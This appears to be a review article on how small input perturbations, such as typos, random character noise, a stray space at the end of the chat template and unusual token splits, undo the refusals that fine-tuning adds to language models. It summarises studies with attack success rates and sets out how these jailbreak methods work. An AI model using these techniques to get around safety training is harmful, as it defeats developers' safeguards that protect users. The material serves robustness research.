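# Why small input perturbations undo behaviour added by fine-tuning

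## What fine-tuning adds and what counts as a small perturbation

A large language model is a program that takes in text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of general text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it, training it much more briefly on selected examples or preferences, to make an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a persona and refuses requests the developer considers harmful. Each of these behaviours is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input. Some dispositions weaken when a user misspells a request or writes it in a dialect, or when software splits the same text into unusual pieces, even though a human reader would still recognise the request. The remedy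 depends on whether the model cannot interpret a misspelled request or interprets it correctly but fails to refuse.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model computes p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that came next more probable. To do this well across a large amount of text, the model has to learn grammar, facts and some tolerance for misspellings, which are common in ordinary writing.

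Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but trains the model on example dialogues. The loss commonly covers only the reply tokens, as in *AlphaToken* (2026). The examples therefore directly shape what the model writes after a prompt, but affect how it processes the prompt only indirectly. Preference training usually follows. Each example pairs a prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply, and methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) raise the likelihood of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred reply would normally be a refusal. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies.

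Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete training data for a family of open models. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version used 2,152,112 prompts, and preference training used 259,922. The experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reused the supervised examples and cut every conversation off at 8,192 tokens. If all 1,944,341 usable examples had reached that limit, they would have totalled about 16 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the pretraining text. Olmo's Instruct model also starts from a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples, so its own total is higher. Refusal accounts for a small part of the supervised data, with about 110,000 of the prompts, roughly one in twenty, coming from three safety datasets.

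Fine-tuning examples are also more alike than pretraining text, at least in their replies. Ettinger and colleagues replaced replies by older models with replies by GPT-4.1, and for many preference pairs they took the preferred reply from one large model and the rejected reply from one small one. Text from a few models tends to share spelling, layout and tone. The prompts are only partly uniform. About 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot that presumably includes typos, and another 100,000 come from a multilingual set.

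Why is so little training enough? One influential answer is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format and style to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, cite an earlier demonstration that 1,000 examples can make a base model follow instructions well. They also give the hypothesis a measurable form. Let θ be the weights of a pretrained model and P a program that may use them. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is then

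C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, is at least δ }.

A low value means that the model needs little extra information to do the task. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and fine-tuning cut that length by several orders of magnitude. Critics of the hypothesis had similarly pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a great deal of fine-tuning. None of the three tasks was refusal, so the result applies to safety training only by analogy.

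Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also teach a response that fails on other kinds of text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, each marked as written by a human or by an AI. The model then judged authorship better on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it ranked human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Switching from news to chat is a change of genre, unlike a misspelling, but the result illustrates the concern that input coverage (the range of spellings, formats and language varieties over which a disposition holds) may be much narrower than the range of text the model can read.

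### Tokens and the chat template

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, so it never receives the letters themselves. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe most tokenisers as compressors, which give common words their own token and break rarer strings into pieces. A tokeniser built on web text might hold "teh" as a single token, because so many people mistype "the".

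Take the harmless line "The capital of Japan is". In most of the tokenisers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, one extra letter has this effect:

| Input | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is | The · capital · of · Japan · is |
| The capitall of Japan is | The · capit · all · of · Japan · is |

The stray "l" replaces the token for "capital" with two others, a fragment and an unrelated common word. The effect depends on the tokeniser. Two of those compared keep "capital" whole and split off only the "l", while the one from Llama 3.2 breaks "doctro", a misspelling of "doctor", into three pieces. Each of these looks like one small mistake to a reader, but it gives the model a different token sequence, from which it has to infer the intended word using the pieces and their surroundings.

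Before the model reads a user's message, software places it inside a chat template, which is fixed text with special markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. Fine-tuning examples use the same template, which a base model has seen rarely or never. The markers seem to matter a good deal. Laubrock cites work that finds much of what chat fine-tuning adds concentrated at the template's tokens, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes signals of refusal at the marker opening the assistant's turn when the request is harmful. The template is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so the difference has to come from the user's words. The model uses those words at the template's later positions through attention, the mechanism by which later positions in a text use information from earlier ones. A typo in the message therefore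 changes the information available at those positions, even though the template stays the same.

The output side also has a weakness, called shallow alignment. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes this as safety training mainly affecting the first few tokens of a reply.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to an input after which a human reader can still work out the original meaning. Clean input is text in standard spelling and format, like the text used in fine-tuning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, task-based test, in which a change preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. In that study, an AI judge checked 2,400 altered questions and found five failures, for example where a change broke up the phrase "greater than".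 For a harmful request, the equivalent test is whether the altered text is still a request for the same thing. Text with heavy noise can fail this test.

Several quite different changes pass.

| Kind | What changes | The example line, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Letters, in ways that fingers slip; usually tokens too | The capitall of Japan is |
| Random character noise | Letters or digits at random places; usually tokens too | The ca5pital of Jap8an is |
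| Changed tokenisation | Tokens only; the visible text is identical | "capital" supplied as "capit" and "al" |
| Dialect | Vocabulary, spelling and grammar, following a community's own rules | Whit's the capital o Japan? |
| Rewording | Words and word order, within the standard language | Japan's capital city is |

Pooling different kinds of perturbation hides large differences in their effects. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst word-level change (such as typos, split words or extra spaces) lowered its accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, and the worst rewording lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Another model wrote the rewordings, and it may have made the questions tidier than a person would have.

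A typing error also changes both the letters and the tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated these effects with a matched control. They misspelled "young" as "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", and compared it with the correct spelling fed in as "y" and "oung". Both inputs have two tokens, so any difference between them comes from the misspelling and not from the number of tokens. Dialect needs separate treatment for another reason, which is that it is neither noise nor a mistake by its speakers. A regional form may be common in pretraining text but nearly absent from fine-tuning examples, which would make it an out-of-distribution input for the fine-tuned disposition.

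### Measuring a lost refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with in a given test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 models by this rate, treating a lower rate as stronger safety. The rate depends on how many tries each request gets and on who or what decides that a reply counts as compliance. Noise can also garble a reply so that it is neither a refusal nor real help, and a judge that checks only whether the model refused will count it as a successful attack.

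Attack success rate has to be measured alongside over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. If noise makes a model refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often, that suggests a general shift towards answering. A drop only in refusals of harmful requests suggests that the model has trouble telling them from harmless ones.

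### Four explanations for the same failure

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when it is spelled correctly but complies when it contains typos. This could happen in at least four ways.

The model may no longer understand the input, in the limited sense that it can't use the content, for instance to answer a question about it. If it can't identify the request, it can't recognise it as one to refuse.

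A model may also understand the perturbed request but not give the fine-tuned response. Even on clean text, a model's answers can fail to reflect information it holds internally. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect whether negated statements were true. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in every model tested, yet several base models answered poorly, and fine-tuning corrected their answers. A perturbation might undo this kind of link between internal information and answers while leaving the information in place.

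A third possibility is that the refusal was already near a threshold. As a crude picture, suppose the model refuses request x when an internal score s(x) exceeds a cutoff c, and a perturbation shifts the score by e. If typos hide the cue for refusing, e will be large and negative for most harmful requests. If s(x) was instead barely above c, a tiny shift is enough to undo the refusal, and any change to the input might cause one. In that case, the same changes should also move some other requests from compliance to refusal.

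Finally, the perturbation may have no effect of its own. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a request that is almost always refused may still occasionally succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 63% when p is 1% and k is 100. So if someone tries 100 misspellings and one works, the success may be due to chance rather than the misspelling.

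Three comparisons help to tell these apart.

| Explanation | Base model on the same noisy input | Ordinary ability under the same noise | Repeated sampling of the clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input not understood | Struggles too | Falls about as far as refusal | Refusals hold |
| Response not triggered | Copes | Mostly holds | Refusals hold |
| Near a threshold | Copes | Mostly holds | Replies to the affected requests are often already mixed |
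| Rare failure found by repeated tries | Copes | Mostly holds | Finds about as many failures in as many tries |

The base model comparison shows how much of the loss predates fine-tuning, which is rarely zero. Across the 14 small base models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, realistic noise removed 15% of the accuracy on English questions and 21% on questions in other languages. A fine-tuned disposition should be called especially fragile only if it loses clearly more than that.

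The easiest way to check whether a model can still read perturbed text is to measure its ordinary ability on that text, and the results often suggest that it can. With one typo inserted, the Gemma 2 models that Tsuji and colleagues tested still identified the word matching a dictionary definition 86% of the time in the smallest version and 95% in the largest, on items that all of them got right without typos. If refusals collapse under noise that lowers accuracy by only a few points, failed reading cannot explain most of the collapse. This comparison is imperfect because a quiz question may remain understandable after a typo that would make a long request unreadable. A stricter test would ask the model to restate or classify the request it failed to refuse, though a competent, on-topic harmful answer is already decent evidence that the model understood the request.

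Repeatedly sampling the clean input is the easiest comparison to overlook. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reported that random changes to harmful requests raised their success rate by up to roughly 11–21% for Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so a clean request gets the same reply every time. It therefore has only one chance to succeed, while the altered versions have many. In further tests that varied the randomness of sampling, the changes sometimes still raised the success rate, which suggests that the extra chances do not explain the whole effect.

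Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave a fine-tuned model coding problems and compared repeated sampling of the clean prompt with greedy answers to many misspelled versions. Clean sampling solved more problems at every number of tries. Solving a coding problem differs from getting past a refusal, but the same comparison is the right one for safety studies. Romanou and colleagues, who ran each prompt once, acknowledge that they cannot separate chance in the model's sampling from the effect of the altered prompt, and treat their estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound. The same caution applies to any attack success rate that compares the best of many noisy tries with a single clean one.

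## Experiments with typing errors and random character noise

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, from November 2024, is the main early experiment on noise and refusals. It tested 17 models on 25 randomly altered copies of each of 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 45 categories evenly. The "monkeys" are attackers with no skill and no feedback from the model, who change some characters at random and try again.

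Some of the alterations replaced, inserted or deleted single characters scattered through the request. Others added one block of random characters before, after or inside the request. In the main runs, the researchers used greedy decoding, so each copy of the request got the model's most likely reply.

Noise raised compliance on nearly every model. Among the safety-trained models with seven or eight billion weights, the most effective of six kinds of noise for each model raised the compliance rate by between 11.6 percentage points (Llama 3.1) and 21.6 points (Qwen 2). Averaged over the three character changes, the rise was 7.0 points on Llama 3.1 and 19.1 on Qwen 2. Without noise, Llama 3.1 complied with 14% of the requests and Qwen 2 with 47%. Some of the request categories are fairly mild, such as legal or medical advice, so compliance is not always alarming.

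Changing characters raised success much more than inserting strings did. On Llama 3, the average increase was 12.1 points for character changes and 1.8 for inserted strings. The researchers suspected that scattered changes disturb the tokens more. Changing more characters raised success further, while lengthening the inserted string had little effect. The number of tries stayed at 25 throughout, so these results are decent evidence that character noise has an effect of its own.

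Larger models tended to be safer, with some exceptions. Phi 3 Medium complied more often than the much smaller Phi 3 Mini, and Qwen 2 7B more often than Qwen 2 1.5B. These rates combine how often a model complies with clean requests and how much noise adds. After subtracting the clean rate, size still helped a little. In each of the three safety-trained families with several sizes, character noise added between 2 and 11 points less on the larger models than on the smallest one.

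GPT-4o, OpenAI's main commercial model at the time, complied with 35% of the clean requests, and deleting characters raised that by 9.3 points, nearly twice as much as any other kind of noise. On the open models, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that stressed safety helped but did not remove the problem. It cut Llama 3's compliance with clean requests from 24% to 9%, but character noise still added about 9 points. Adversarial training and circuit breakers, two defences applied through further fine-tuning, also lowered compliance.

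### When a noisy request counts as a success

Even a model that rarely complies with a request may do so by chance at least once in 25 tries. If it complies in 1% of independent tries, the probability of at least one compliant reply is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

The same sum applies to mistakes by the judge. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* another language model decided whether each reply complied. If such a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a hundred, it will wrongly flag about 22% of requests when each has 25 replies. The researchers therefore set a threshold. Let cⱼ be 1 if the judge counts reply j as compliant and 0 if it does not. A request with k copies counts as a success only if

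(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k > γ.

The threshold γ determines how many replies must be compliant to count as a success. With 25 copies, γ = 0 requires one, γ = 0.04 requires two and γ = 0.08 requires three. To choose γ, three of the researchers divided 1,220 sets of 25 replies among themselves, labelled them by hand, and looked for the value that best balanced false alarms against missed successes. They settled on three compliant replies when the noise replaced characters, two when it inserted or deleted them, and one when it added a string at the beginning or end. For replaced characters, requiring three replies instead of one cut false alarms from 19.7% to 4.9% but raised the share of real successes missed from 0% to 10.2%.

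The threshold also filters out most lucky one-offs. With a perfect judge and independent tries, a request would count as a success this often:

| Chance of compliance per try | At least 1 of 25 | At least 2 of 25 | At least 3 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 72% | 36% | 13% |
| 10% | 93% | 73% | 46% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the rule used to count successes. Replacing characters raised success on Llama 3 by 25.1 points under the one-reply rule and by 10.2 under the three-reply rule. Character changes also had to pass a stricter test than strings added at the beginning or end, which makes their advantage over those strings more convincing.

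### How much of the effect is resampling

The threshold doesn't settle whether the noise was needed at all. For that, the clean request has to get 25 tries too. The researchers ran this comparison by sampling replies at random. They used two temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of each token is). At the lower one, the results for deleted characters look like this:

| Model | Clean, one greedy reply | Deleted characters, 25 greedy replies | Clean, 25 sampled replies | Deleted characters, 25 sampled replies |
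|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 30% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 38% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 66% | 72% | 70% |

Resampling the clean request raised Llama 3's rate from 24% to 39%, almost as high as deletion had raised it under greedy decoding. On Qwen 2, resampling raised the rate more than deletion had. On all five models, the increase from resampling alone was more than half the increase from deletion.

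Adding noise on top of sampling usually reduced the attacker's success. At the lower temperature, it did so on seven of the eight models, averaged over all six kinds of noise. Deletion was the exception, adding about 8 points there on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, though almost nothing on Llama 3.1. At the higher temperature, deletion added between 4 and 7 points on the same three models but did 9 points worse than plain resampling on Llama 3.1.

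This comparison probably understates the effect of noise. The reported clean rate is the same whichever threshold applies to the noisy requests, which implies that a clean request needed only one compliant reply out of 25 to count as a success, while a request with character changes needed two or three. If one reply is enough for both, character changes raise success on seven of the eight models at the lower temperature, by 12.5 points on average on Llama 3. But that rule also counts the judge's false alarms, which were common on noisy requests. The fair figure is probably somewhere in between, which would mean that noise has a real effect on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 and a doubtful one on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.

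Repeated tries can also help in more than one way. Greedy decoding leaves almost no randomness in the reply, so if an altered copy gets a compliant greedy reply, the alteration changed what the model was most likely to write. Trying 25 copies provides 25 alterations to choose from, though most of them may do nothing or even make compliance less likely.

Something similar happened with Zephyr, a model without explicit safety training. It complied with 85.6% of the clean requests. With a random string on the end, average compliance across the altered copies fell to between 81.5% and 83.3%, depending on the string's length. Yet at least one of the 25 copies succeeded for 94% to 96% of requests. On this model, at least, the apparent benefit of noise came entirely from having many tries. The same average for character changes on the safety-trained models would be useful, since it would show directly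 whether one ordinary mistake weakens refusal.

Two checks from research on maths questions would also help studies of refusals. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared altered questions, chosen because they might make a model fail, with the original questions sampled the same number of times. Repeated sampling alone raised the failure rate, but the altered questions raised it more in every setting. The researchers then ran each alteration that had caused a failure five more times. The models kept failing at a high rate, whereas failures due to chance would mostly have disappeared. These results concern only maths and deliberately chosen changes.

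Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that trying many altered versions of a request gets past a model's refusals far more often than repeating the original request as many times. However, an altered request that has worked once usually fails when sent again.

Models sometimes change whether they refuse a request even when the input stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 runs. Across only the five runs at the highest temperature, 13%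 to 24% did.

Even greedy decoding gave inconsistent labels for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. A single greedy reply to a clean request is therefore a slightly unreliable baseline too.

A change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a flip, so not all of these flips are lapses into harm. Their frequency also varied by topic. Of the 112 requests that keyword matching assigned to copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the replies became less coherent. In a test of typos on a benchmark with many copyright requests, many answers would probably change even without the typos.

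### Typos and rewordings in ordinary use

Most people who mistype a request aren't trying to attack the model, and they send it only once. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful queries with realistic changes, including typos and paraphrases. The changes made the models' behaviour less stable, turning some refusals into unsafe replies and some unsafe replies into refusals.

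If many requests sit near the threshold for refusal, typos should cause flips in both directions. But chance alone would also produce such flips, as happened in Larsen's runs with no change to the input. To separate these explanations, researchers have to test whether a typo changes the label more often than rerunning the clean request does, and whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other.

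One result from *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* does suggest a threshold. The researchers compressed some models by storing their weights as four-bit numbers, which slightly disturbs everything the models compute. On Llama 3, this raised compliance with clean requests by only 1 point, but compliance under character noise by 15. Clean requests seem to have had a margin that absorbed the effect of compression, while noisy requests had already lost that margin. The effect was small on Llama 2, so it may be peculiar to Llama 3.

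Rewording can also change whether a model refuses a harmless request. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts by generating five paraphrases of each of 2,000 risky-looking ones. They used greedy decoding. The paraphrases changed words and tone but contained no typos, so the study is relevant to over-refusal and to how stable refusals are in general.

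The study compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how much they differed in their tokens, in the model's predictions, and in the probability the model assigned to the text. About half of the refusals by the two Llama 2 models scored above the cutoff for severe "confusion", while Qwen 3 had almost none, even though it refused more often than Qwen 2.5. So a model can refuse more often without its score getting worse. The score is hard to interpret because it rises when the refused and accepted prompts differ more in their tokens, which could also mean that the prompts weren't very similar. A count of how often a paraphrase reverses the decision would be easier to compare with the typo studies.

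A simpler and more useful comparison in the same work looks at rewordings that stayed close to the original in meaning but shared few of its characters. Mistral 7B refused 9.8% of those with risky-looking wording and 6.4% of those without, or about 18 refusals against 11, so the difference could be chance. It fits Larsen's exploratory finding that harmful requests containing obvious words such as "bomb" or "hack" get slightly more consistent treatment. If models rely on such words as cues for refusing, a typo in one of them should matter more than a typo elsewhere. Uniformly random noise is a poor test of this because it mostly lands on other words.

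### Ordinary ability under noise

Noise also lowers scores on tasks unrelated to refusal. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning made answers more accurate overall, but it reduced the average loss from noise only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38 across six benchmarks and three kinds of word-level noise. On two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number of typos grew.

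The accuracy losses of a few points can't be compared directly with the rises in attack success. Romanou and colleagues measured accuracy in single runs, so their figures don't include the effect of repeated tries, which can turn a 1% failure rate into 22%. None of these studies measured refusals and ordinary answers on the same model with the same noise and number of tries, so we can't conclude from them that refusals are more fragile than ordinary answers.

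Comparing kinds of noise gives better evidence, because if noise simply made the model worse at everything, the kind that does more damage to accuracy should also do more damage to refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, Romanou and colleagues found that padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks and line breaks lowered accuracy by as much as 21.6 points, while changes to words lowered it by as much as 9.4. For refusals by the same model, scattered character changes had a larger effect than added random strings, which reverses the order. However, the padding differed from the random strings, and it may have disrupted the multiple-choice format more than the model's understanding of the question.

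Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested more realistic typing errors. Their program imitates the mistakes people make on each language's keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed by different hands. In English, human judges found 10 out of 15 of the resulting sentences natural, against about 5 out of 15 for random errors. The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families in 12 languages. Half were base models, and the other half were their instruction-tuned versions, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions.

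The comparison between instruction-tuned models and their base models is the most relevant one for fine-tuned behaviour, although the tasks covered reading, reasoning and translation, not refusals. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not consistently make the models more robust. In many cases, the tuned model lost at least as many points to typos as its base model. On grade-school maths with four typos for every ten words, for example, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33. When two models lose the same number of points, the one with the higher starting score loses a smaller proportion of it. Still, these results give no evidence that fine-tuning on mostly clean examples teaches a model to handle text with typos.

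Larger models again did somewhat better, though not in every family. With one typo for every ten words, the smallest tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, while the Qwen models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Scores in English fell only a little, by 5.6% for Qwen and 3.0% for OLMo, and rose slightly for Gemma. Since the studies of random noise and refusals discussed here used English requests, this suggests that light typing errors leave most of those requests readable to the models.

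Realistic errors were also much less damaging than random ones. On the maths problems, with seven typos for every ten words, a tuned Gemma model scored 38.8 with keyboard-style errors and 12.0 with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed models to similar human mistakes. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* drew its characters at random from all those on a standard keyboard, including symbols, so its results may well overstate how much ordinary typing errors weaken refusals. Its results for deletions may be more realistic, since a missing letter looks much the same whether a person or a program left it out.

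### Tests on the models of 2026

No developer or outside group appears to have published a test of refusals under typing noise for a frontier model released in 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in May, the robustness chapter has two headings, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Some jailbreak tests may include altered spelling, but a combined jailbreak score would not show the effect of typos alone.

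The refusal results with random noise come mainly from 2024 models. The most capable models with published noise tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, have results only for accuracy. Newer models may well refuse more reliably under noise, but the accuracy results are a reason not to assume so. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost about as much accuracy to word-level noise as Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model.

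## Experiments that change the tokens but not the visible text

When a typo undoes a refusal, the model may have failed to recognise the altered words. Some researchers avoid this problem by making only changes that a reader can't see. They add an invisible character outside the user's message, or split the same message into different tokens. Because the visible text stays the same, altered words can't explain a change in the model's behaviour, but the model may still have trouble combining unfamiliar tokens.

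### One extra space in the chat template

One of these experiments began with a mistake. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, report that an error in other work left a space at the very end of the chat template for Vicuna, an open chat model. The space came after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and with it in place Vicuna often answered harmful requests instead of refusing them. The researchers then tested the change on 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The version that Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) published at the AAAI conference covers 14 open models. These are the shares of requests that most of them did not refuse:

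| Model | Standard template | With a space at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Original Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Most of these changes are far too large to be chance, though MPT's rise of six requests is less certain. The space was a single fixed change, whereas the studies of character noise used the best of many random ones. Model size predicted resistance poorly. Qwen2 with 72 billion weights lost over a third of its refusals, while Llama 2 lost none with either 7 or 13 billion.

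Lin and colleagues also gave Mistral-7B school maths problems with and without the space. The space lowered the model's maths score only slightly but cut its refusals from 79 in 100 to 42. The refusals are therefore unlikely to have fallen because the model could no longer understand its prompts. The noise studies lacked this comparison.

The researchers also tested two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through interfaces that let developers add text at the same point. The space did not weaken refusal in either model, but other single characters raised the share of non-refusals from 0% to as much as 33% on Claude and from 19% to as much as 58% on GPT-3.5.

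### Why a space might lead to a list

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the way tokenisers handle spaces. In English text, a tokeniser usually joins each space to the word after it, so that "capital" and the space before it form a single token. A space gets its own token only in unusual places. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenisers and recorded what came after each lone space. For five of the six tokenisers, a number followed at least 96% of the time. For Falcon's, a number followed 53% of the time and punctuation 34%.

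A model pretrained on such text should therefore learn to predict a number after a lone space. At the start of a reply, a likely number is the "1" that opens a list, and a numbered list is usually an answer. Since the first token strongly influences the rest of a reply, the model then tends to continue with an answer. On this account, a pattern learned in pretraining overrides the refusal that fine-tuning added.

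If that explanation is right, replies should begin with numbers when the template ends in a space. No replies did so without the space, but with it 98% of Guanaco's did, as did 97% of Mistral's and 82% of Vicuna's. Even with the space, no replies from ChatGLM, Falcon, MPT or the original Llama began with a number, although all four models refused less often. The 2024 version of the paper described the shift to numbers as common to every model except Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the 2025 version says only that several models shifted. The original Llama fits the explanation especially poorly, because the first token of its reply was a space whether or not the template already ended in one, yet adding the space almost eliminated its refusals.

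Lin and colleagues also compared the whole range of likely first tokens. Let A be the k tokens that a model rates most likely to begin its reply under the standard template, and B the k most likely with the space added. The overlap is

|A ∩ B| / k,

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For values of k from 5 to 100, the affected models had very low overlap, so the space had changed much more than the single most likely token. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, the overlap at k = 100 was almost complete. Low overlap doesn't always mean lost refusals, though. MPT had some of the lowest overlap of any model, but its non-refusals rose by only six points.

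Pretraining alone can't explain why the Llama models resisted, because the tested version of Vicuna and Llama 2's chat version share a base model and a tokeniser. Lin and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 normally begins its replies with a space, but went straight on to a word when the template already ended in one. The added space was apparently the token Llama 2 would have written anyway, so the refusal could follow as usual. The researchers suspect that the model learned this at some step in its fine-tuning. The explanation doesn't obviously extend to Llama 3, whose replies began with neither a space nor a word, with or without the added space.

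To test the idea, they fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, but added a space token to the start of each example for one copy. With the space in the template, the copy trained without it failed to refuse 99% of the harmful requests, compared with 23% for the copy trained with it. So fine-tuning can remove most of this weakness. But punctuation marks still bypassed the retrained model's refusals, which suggests that it had learned to handle one particular token rather than unexpected tokens in general.

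One limit of these results is the scoring, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as harmful. When the researchers checked 80 replies by hand, this rule was right for 74. Its errors matter most for the characters other than the space, which produced gibberish more often. The models are also old, and none is close to the leading models of 2026.

Ordinary chatbot users type inside the template and can't add anything after it. Lin and colleagues present the change as a way to study models, not as a practical attack. Developers who set up open models themselves are the most likely to make it by accident. They have to reproduce the template used in fine-tuning, which model makers often document poorly, and can easily add a stray space.

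### Splitting the same text differently

An extra space is still a change to the text, even if nobody sees it. Retokenisation leaves every character in place and changes only where the text is divided. If x is a piece of text, its possible tokenisations are

T(x) = { t : joining the tokens of t gives x }.

The same text can be split into tokens in many ways, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokeniser always produces the same split for a given text, so a model trains almost entirely on these standard splits. A model that treated all splits of a text as equivalent would give nearly the same output for any two of them.

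Fine-tuned models can keep most of their performance when the same text is split into different tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. When every character was its own token, they kept 91%, 79% and 62%, respectively. An unusual split can also improve performance. Grouping the digits of large numbers from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's score on addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

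Most of this tolerance appears during supervised fine-tuning. When a question was split into single characters, base models produced text full of odd spellings and repetitions, while fine-tuned models answered fluently. Yet the base model could read the split words almost as well. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated unusually split words correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the fine-tuned version. Neither could reliably tell an unusual split of a correctly spelled word from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes. The base model continues in the same style, mistakes included, whereas the fine-tuned version has learned to reply fluently whatever the question looks like.

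This is evidence against the simple view that fine-tuned behaviour holds only on clean input. Fine-tuning adds the disposition to answer fluently, and here that disposition carried over to token sequences absent from the fine-tuning examples. The carry-over depended on the dialogue format. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways and measured what share of the words in its replies were common English words. The share was 79% with the usual chat template, and a plain question-and-answer layout also worked. When they joined each question directly to its answer with no template, the share fell to 7%.

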